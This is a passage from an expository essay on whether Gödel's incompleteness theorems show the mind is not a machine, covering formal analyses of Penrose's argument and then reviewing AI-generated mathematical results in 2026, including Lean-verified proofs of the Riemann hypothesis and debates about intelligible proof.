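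EA avoids the contradiction because K applies to sentences and not to their codes. The diagonal lemma works on codes, so it does not produce D.

Reinhardt proved that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT, so anyone who accepts EAT's axioms has to accept the disjunction. The two claims that lead up to it are also theorems of EAT.

### A machine that does not know which machine it is

Reinhardt distinguished three versions of mechanism. Let F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on be a list of all formal systems:

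- ∃e (K = Fₑ). Some system proves exactly what people can prove. Reinhardt showed that this is consistent with EAT.
- K∃e (K = Fₑ). People can prove that there is such a system. Reinhardt conjectured that this is consistent with EAT too, and Timothy Carlson proved it in a paper of 2000.
- ∃e K(K = Fₑ). There is a particular system that people can prove to be the right one. Reinhardt showed that this contradicts EAT.

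The contradiction follows from Gödel's claim about systems that people can prove correct, because anyone who could prove that K equals Fₑ could also prove that Fₑ contains only truths.

The position of the K matters because we can prove that something exists without being able to identify it. For example, we can prove that a large number is not prime without knowing any of its factors. Similarly, as far as these axioms go, people could prove that their mathematical abilities are those of some program without being able to prove which one. Benacerraf had suggested in reply to Lucas that we might be machines without being able to find out which ones, and Reinhardt's theorem shows that this idea is at least coherent.

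Therefore, no argument from EAT's axioms alone can refute mechanism. Koellner deliberately gives K strong axioms, because the more powerful the idealized mind is, the easier it should be to show that it exceeds every machine. He thinks EAT covers every assumption Lucas and the early Penrose stated, so they would need a new premise to refute mechanism.

"Know" here means "prove mathematically", so neuroscientists might still find the program by studying brains. But people could not prove that it makes no mistakes.

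Penrose (1996) grants that such an unknowable system is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. It would have to handle mathematics beyond standard set theory, and he doubts that natural selection could have produced it, because such mathematics was of no use to our remote ancestors. He suggests that selection favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. But a general computational ability could have spread in the same way, so evolution gives little reason to prefer his view.

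Penrose also argued that if F captured human reasoning, we could check its axioms and rules one at a time, and we would hardly be relying on rules we find dubious. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) replies that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no. We could use Craig's method to convert such a program into a system with axioms and rules, but the rules might be as hard to assess as the brain itself. The reply applies equally to neural networks.

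### Penrose's second argument

In his book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose put forward an argument that does not require anyone to examine F and see that it is sound. "I am F" is short for "F captures all the methods of mathematical proof that people can in principle use". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the new axiom "I am F". On our supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is also sound.
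4. Therefore the Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now proved the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)".
6. F captures all my proofs, so F proves this conditional.
7. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′) by modus ponens. This contradicts step 4.
8. So I am not F, whatever formal system F is.

Chalmers thought that most commentators had missed this argument and that it was much better than the earlier ones. Lucas had to see from outside that F is consistent, whereas Penrose needs only to suppose that he is F and to trust his own methods.

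Chalmers therefore looked for the mistake in that confidence. Using a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, another commentator on the book, he argued that any reasoner, machine or not, that is certain of its own consistency contradicts itself. Suppose the reasoner considers a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence", where believing means accepting as beyond doubt. The derivation of the second incompleteness theorem, with belief in place of provability, then shows that the reasoner's beliefs are inconsistent.

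The derivation uses only Löb's conditions and the diagonal lemma, and does not assume that a program lists the beliefs. So if Penrose reaches a contradiction from "I am F" and "I know that I am sound", this does not show that "I am F" is false. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot know it beyond doubt.

One does not have to go that far. In EAT, people can prove without contradiction that whatever they prove is true, because K does not apply to codes and the troublesome sentence is not available. But this does not help Penrose, since mechanism is consistent with EAT.

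Penrose replied that a being can be certain of its own soundness without contradiction if that soundness concerns only a limited class of sentences. He imagines a being that asserts exactly the true universal arithmetical statements. It may also believe, without asserting it, that all its assertions are true. The sentence that would lead to a contradiction, "this being does not assert this sentence", is not a universal arithmetical statement, so the being never has to decide whether to assert it.

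The example is correct, but the same limit undermines the argument. Step 6 requires F to prove the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)". "I am F" is a claim about everything people can prove, so the conditional is not a universal arithmetical statement. If F contains only universal arithmetical statements, it does not contain the conditional, and step 7 does not follow.

### The search for a consistent version

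Per Lindström and other logicians also found the argument inconclusive, though it was harder to agree on what is wrong with it. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, identified a dilemma. The argument seems to apply "true" and "knowable" to all sentences, including sentences about truth and knowability, and on that reading its premises are inconsistent. The usual restrictions on these words either make the reasoning invalid or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

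Johannes Stern's *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* formalizes the argument and finds that every step is correct given only two principles about K: whatever is absolutely provable is true, and whatever we prove is absolutely provable. But these principles also produced the contradiction with the sentence D, and Penrose's argument cannot avoid D the way EA does, because it has to apply K to codes. Anything can be derived from contradictory principles, so deriving from them that the mind is not a machine does not show that this is true.

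Stern then tried stating the principles in terms of truth, so that a good theory of truth might remove the contradiction. To get from step 2 to step 3 and on to G(F′), one needs the following:

- If A, then A is true.
- If A → B and A are both true, then B is true.
- A sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when it holds. In particular, 0 = 1 is not true.

These principles are also contradictory. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not true", and suppose ¬L. Then L is true, by the equivalence, and ¬L is true, by the first principle. By modus ponens, 0 = 1 would also be true, which it is not. So L holds. By the first principle L is then true, which contradicts L. Stern found a similar contradiction when he applied the principles only to sentences without the word "true". He concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalization of the argument.

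Koellner examined the argument within a theory of truth that avoids the paradoxes. His system, DTK, adds K to a theory that Feferman published in 2008. In this theory some sentences are determinate, meaning either true or false, and others, such as L, are not. All sentences of arithmetic are determinate. One can infer "A is true" or "A is absolutely provable" from A only if A is determinate.

Koellner (2018) reports in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* that DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but that Penrose's argument is invalid in it. Penrose treats "I am F" as true in step 3 and the conditional as something people can prove in step 6, but neither sentence is determinate in DTK. Koellner also shows that DTK can neither prove nor refute that the mind is a machine, and that the same holds for the claim that some problems are beyond human proof, even with stronger axioms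 for K. He gives reasons to expect the same from other plausible theories of truth, but this remains a judgment because nobody can survey all possible theories.

Stern (2018) shows in *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?* that one can prove the mind is not a machine in KF, a well-known theory of truth. KF proves L and also proves that L is not true. According to KF, neither L nor ¬L is true, so "L or ¬L" is not true either. People can prove only truths, so they cannot prove "L or ¬L". Every machine that reasons with classical logic does prove it, so no such machine equals the mind.

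This does not vindicate Penrose, because any advantage here lies with the machine, which proves a logical truth that the idealized mind cannot. The argument doesn't use the incompleteness theorems, and KF proves its conclusion but cannot prove that the conclusion is true. Stern considers the result a side effect of an odd feature of KF and doubts that a convincing version exists.

Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan defend part of Penrose's argument in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (*Logic and Logical Philosophy*, 2021). They take "I am F" to mean only that F and K contain the same sentences of arithmetic. This claim is determinate, so the two steps that Koellner rejected become legitimate. But the conclusion is weaker than Penrose's. If some system matches people on all of arithmetic, people can know some sentence outside arithmetic that the system does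 not prove.

To see why, suppose F proves only truths. Let F′ be F plus the axiom that F proves only truths and matches K on arithmetic. If this axiom is true, F′ is sound, so G(F′) is true. People can therefore prove the conditional "if the axiom is true, then G(F′)". If F proved it too, F′ would prove its own Gödel sentence. So F does not prove the conditional, although it matches people on arithmetic. This is possible because the conditional mentions K, so it is not a sentence of arithmetic.

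This gap matters little to the question of whether a machine can do mathematics. F would prove every theorem about whole numbers that people could ever prove. The only further sentences people could prove would be certain ones about how F compares with them, and another machine that started from the same assumptions about K could prove those too.

A machine might also prove sentences of arithmetic that people cannot. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, argue that people could never know that such a machine is consistent. As stated, this is wrong, because the proof assumes, as Lucas did, that a consistent system proves only truths. People can prove that PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but it proves the false sentence ¬Con(PA), which cannot be in K.

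The conclusion does hold for universal arithmetical statements, since a consistent system that contains Robinson arithmetic proves only true ones. If people know that F is consistent and F proves such a statement, they can check the proof and know that the statement is true. So a machine could go beyond K on questions like Goldbach's conjecture only by using a system that people could never be certain is consistent. If people can know that Lean's axioms are true, everything a machine proves in Lean is in K, even if no actual person could read the proof.

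### The idealized mathematician

The debate depends on K being a definite collection, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. By the first axiom for K, the idealized mind knows every truth of first-order logic. Koellner points out that most of these truths have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. He accepts the axiom for the sake of argument, comparing the debate to Kafka's castle, where everything proceeds rationally once one accepts an implausible scenario. But he thinks the idealization is itself unjustified.

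Penrose defends it by arguing that mathematicians can normally correct their errors, given enough time, so there must be an ideal standard they are trying to meet. He thinks that anyone who denies this attacks the basis of mathematics. But a standard for checking proofs from given axioms does not settle which axioms an ideal mathematician would accept. More time and paper would let a person finish longer proofs in PA or ZFC, though it is much less clear that they would lead everyone to agree on axioms about very large infinite sets.

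Penrose assumed that an argument that convinces one mathematician will convince any other who fully understands it. Avron disagrees. Euclid accepted only potential infinity, the idea that a process such as counting can always continue, and from the Greeks to Gauss almost all mathematicians rejected proofs about completed infinite collections. Today most accept them. An idealized Euclid and an idealized Gödel might therefore be able to prove different things. Avron's other example is the debate itself, in which Lucas and Penrose insist that their proofs are valid although almost every logician rejects them.

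He also disputes that the disjunction is a mathematical fact. The theorems of Gödel and Tarski imply that any definite collection of arithmetical sentences differs either from the collection of all true ones or from the theorems of every formal system. Gödel's disjunction follows only if K is such a collection, and no theorem shows that K is definite. Avron notes that the same reasoning could "prove" a disjunction about everything that machines can demonstrate.

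We can make the question definite by deciding what the ideal mathematician may accept. If K contains exactly the arithmetical theorems of ZFC, a simple program can list it, and mechanism is true. If K contains every true sentence of arithmetic, no program can, and mechanism is false. Real mathematicians accept more than ZFC proves, such as the consistency of ZFC, but nobody has said how much more an ideal one would accept.

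## Judging by results: what machines have proved

We can find out whether a machine outdoes real mathematicians on the problems they care about by giving it such problems and examining its proofs, without defining an ideal mathematician.

Early tests used contest problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) puts the tipping point in July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Olympiad problems have known answers, so the result did not show whether the models could do research.

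First Proof, a project run by a team of 11, set harder problems. Around the time of its first round, in early 2026, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that the best public models had begun to prove minor theorems useful to mathematicians. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the work of four AI systems for a later round. Between them, the systems passed on seven of the ten problems.

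Using thirty graders for ten problems takes a lot of labour, and AI systems soon produced hundreds of proofs. Much of the later record therefore depends on proof assistants.

### How the systems work

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers then train it on problems, rewarding successful attempts. It can write a proof in ordinary prose or in Lean, whose kernel accepts or rejects it.

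Suppose the goal is again the law 1 + x = x + 1. The model might first propose that both sides are equal by calculation. Lean computes a sum by working through the second number, so it can turn x + 1 into "the number after x" but cannot simplify 1 + x while x is unknown. It rejects the attempt and returns an error message. Given that message, the model tries induction, which is also needed to prove the law in PA, and the kernel accepts the proof.

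For a hard theorem, the model goes through many such rounds and also has to generate intermediate statements worth proving. With resolution provers such as Vampire, people mostly supply those statements.

The website Left to Solve runs this loop in public. It lists 57,410 open problems, 1,939 of them already stated in Lean. A volunteer's AI system picks a problem, works on it on the volunteer's computer and sends in a proof, which a checker accepts or rejects.

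Gödel's theorem applies differently to the language model and to Lean. A language model's answers to all possible prompts contradict one another, so they don't form a consistent formal system, and the next version of the model would answer differently anyway. The theorem puts no limit on such a fallible machine, as Turing noted in 1947. Lean's rules are a fixed formal system. If that system is consistent, no model can get the kernel to accept a proof of the system's Gödel sentence. But the same is true of a person who submits proofs to Lean, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to prove fewer of the provable statements than people do.

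### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break the results down:

- The model solved 63% of the 372 problems completely, and special cases of another 27%. So it completely solved about 6% of the problems it received.
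- 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof.
- 78 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement.
- The average result took about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber gets, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at 100 to 1,000 dollars.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta report that most of the results each came from a single prompt. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much the other prompts helped, for instance by suggesting a method.

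A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. A proof assistant's kernel is designed to catch such errors. Leech and colleagues count 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

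Two of the results bear on questions that have come up before. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had long known that their real parts lie between 0 and 1, but apart from a sliver that gets ever narrower, they could not exclude any of that strip. The model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry none has a real part below 1/8 either. (OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so three hours is probably a poor guide to what it cost.)

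The other result concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which Matiyasevich settled for whole numbers in 1970. Whether a program can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions stayed open for another 56 years, because nobody could single out the whole numbers among the fractions with a formula of the form "there are fractions such that …". The model's 62-page proof that no program can decide this does not need such a formula, and it uses two other new results from the same release.

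At least some of these proofs apply known techniques in places where nobody had thought to try them. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, includes one from Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a certain object from the theory of dynamical systems. He found this trick in the solutions of two problems with no obvious connection, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". He also points out that human mathematicians, too, are said to get by on a few tricks.

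### Counting famous problems

OpenAI chose which problems to pose, so a fairer measure uses a list that OpenAI did not choose. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many have been settled. Of the top 100, 32 were settled in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most settled in any one year was four.

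The count includes problems that people solved with heavy use of AI, not only those that AI solved alone. How often papers mention a problem measures its fame, which is only loosely related to its difficulty. But mentions do reflect what mathematicians talk about, and an eightfold jump over the best previous year is hard to explain by anything other than AI.

djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This weakens Dean and Naibo's reply that machines succeed mainly where they can generate and test candidates, since the successes of 2026 are mostly not of that type. Searching for proofs of general statements may be harder, as they expected, but evidently not too hard.

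Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different from famous problems that AI may have solved only because they happened to be easy for it. His reason is that for three decades people had named it in advance as the result that would signal very advanced AI. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters expected it in 2035.

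### The Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026 Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which someone at the company asked its AI, Claude, to resolve the hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reports that the attempt produced an unintended new result, along with a Lean proof of it.

Levent Alpöge released the full proof on 20 November. He is a number theorist and junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows who now works at Anthropic (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He had planned since his student days to work on the problem eventually, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant.

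By his account, the proof builds on a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, about equations over finite number systems. The method limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so there are at most d solutions. Stepanov's method makes the polynomial vanish several times at each solution, as (x − 2)³ does at 2. If it vanishes m times at each, the bound drops to d/m.

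Stepanov's method relies on repeated zeros, which are detected by differentiating. Nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so the method did not seem to work for the primes. Alpöge noticed that an argument among OpenAI's results was Stepanov's method without the repetition. He steered the work towards a toy case that combined two quite different ideas, and then to the right analogue for the real problem. Claude then took over much of the work. It proposed imitating the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For primes up to X, it proposed a chain of length √X. Alpöge says this suggestion is the one that would astonish his colleagues. He admits that he has little mastery of the theory it belongs to, and that Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

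Alpöge spent weeks choosing directions and judging which of Claude's ideas to follow, so Claude did not work alone. But he used Claude as more than a calculator, since the part that made the proof work is the part he understands least.

He published no paper, because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. What he published was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after checking four things:

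1. The statement is right. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Someone wrote a separate file that contains only the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
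4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last check addressed possible bugs in the kernel, such as those that Lean's developers had fixed in July. The community ran the checkers on an exported file containing only the proof, so that any malicious code in the Lean sources would have no effect. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem. That proof assumes set theory, and by the second incompleteness theorem it has to assume something that Lean cannot prove.

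Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used an AI coding tool to help run his own tests. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists five theorems in the release, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a family of similar functions. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also searched the source files for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption.

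On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein checked its compact edition the next day:

| | Original | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | about 17 million | about 76,000 |
| Files | 175,187 | 794 |
| Axioms | Lean's three | Lean's three |
| Kernels in Rubinstein's check | 2 | 6 |

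The original is more than 200 times as long, so most of it is probably repetition and unnecessary steps. This fits Alpöge's expectation that the argument would soon become much simpler.

By coincidence, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same generalized hypothesis on the day of Alpöge's release. Masullo had written it without AI, and a colleague had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours of the posting, several people had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find.

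### What such a record is evidence for

So far, no barrier has appeared among the problems people care about. If undecidability or the length of proofs put mathematicians' questions out of machines' reach, we would expect successes to become rarer as the problems get more important, and they have not. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) reports that, in the same week as the short Riemann proof, Anthropic released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the question behind Gödel's letter to von Neumann.

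The failures are harder to interpret. OpenAI's model produced no publishable result on about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems. Some of these may be independent of the usual axioms, but a failed three-hour search is almost no evidence of that, and people have failed to solve most of them for much longer. A later model may solve them.

Machines have found proofs that actual people had looked for and missed, in some cases for more than a century, but these results don't show anything about ideal minds. Lucas claimed only that each machine misses some sentence that he can prove, so he could accept every result in this section without changing his mind. Nor do the results show that machines go beyond what is absolutely provable, since an ideal mathematician who accepts Lean's axioms could check any Lean proof.

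### Proofs that nobody follows

Whether this counts as outdoing mathematicians depends on what mathematicians want from a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by developing a singularity. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede replied that the company had produced an answer but not a solution.

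De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof lets people grasp why the theorem is true, explain it to one another and build on it. For most of history the two went together, because nobody could write down a very complicated logical proof without first understanding the ideas behind it, but AI has separated them. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution needs both, and they are equally critical of grand ideas with too little proof, which can block a field instead of opening it. They quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Navier–Stokes problem, on why it wants a proof: "not only certitude, but also understanding".

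The two notions can differ even within one announcement. Torres summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but the kernel never checked the written argument that someone would read to understand why the theorem is true.

The mathematician Terence Tao had worried about this before the announcement. In a post of 3 September, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers already simulate fluids well, so an answer to the Navier–Stokes question would hardly change weather forecasting. The problem was valuable because working on it could lead to further progress in the field, and he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution might spoil it for that purpose. This concern is serious, but it applies less to problems like the Riemann hypothesis,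 where many other theorems depended on the answer itself.

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three more results that came out on 20 November by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, had both a version people could read and a Lean version. A new Navier–Stokes proof had a clear strategy but still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

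If the remaining work is digestion, mathematicians might reward it more. Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that proofs were always a proxy for the true goal, human understanding, and that they are becoming less useful as a proxy. Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, wants academic credit for "motivated explanations" comparable to what people have received for new proofs.

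Others think the complaint goes too far. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, arguing in part that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compared this to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan who had wanted his strange new identities. On this view, a correct proof is valuable even before anyone understands it, because people can use the theorem at once and study the proof later.

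Aaronson still sees a reason to keep human understanding central, because he expects that mathematicians would do new things with the ideas in all 372 results if they absorbed them. The alternative he mentions is to leave the understanding and the applications to AI too. In *The End of Mathematics*, Daniel Litt (2026), a mathematician at Toronto, tells a story in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics, but progress stalls amid a flood of new output. He offers it as a warning, not a prediction.

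De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than a certified answer, but that doesn't mean machines can supply only answers. The Euler proof, which humans wrote with heavy AI assistance, meets both of De Toffoli and Duede's standards. As of late November, the Riemann proof did not. By then Rubinstein had put together a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about sums over prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright.
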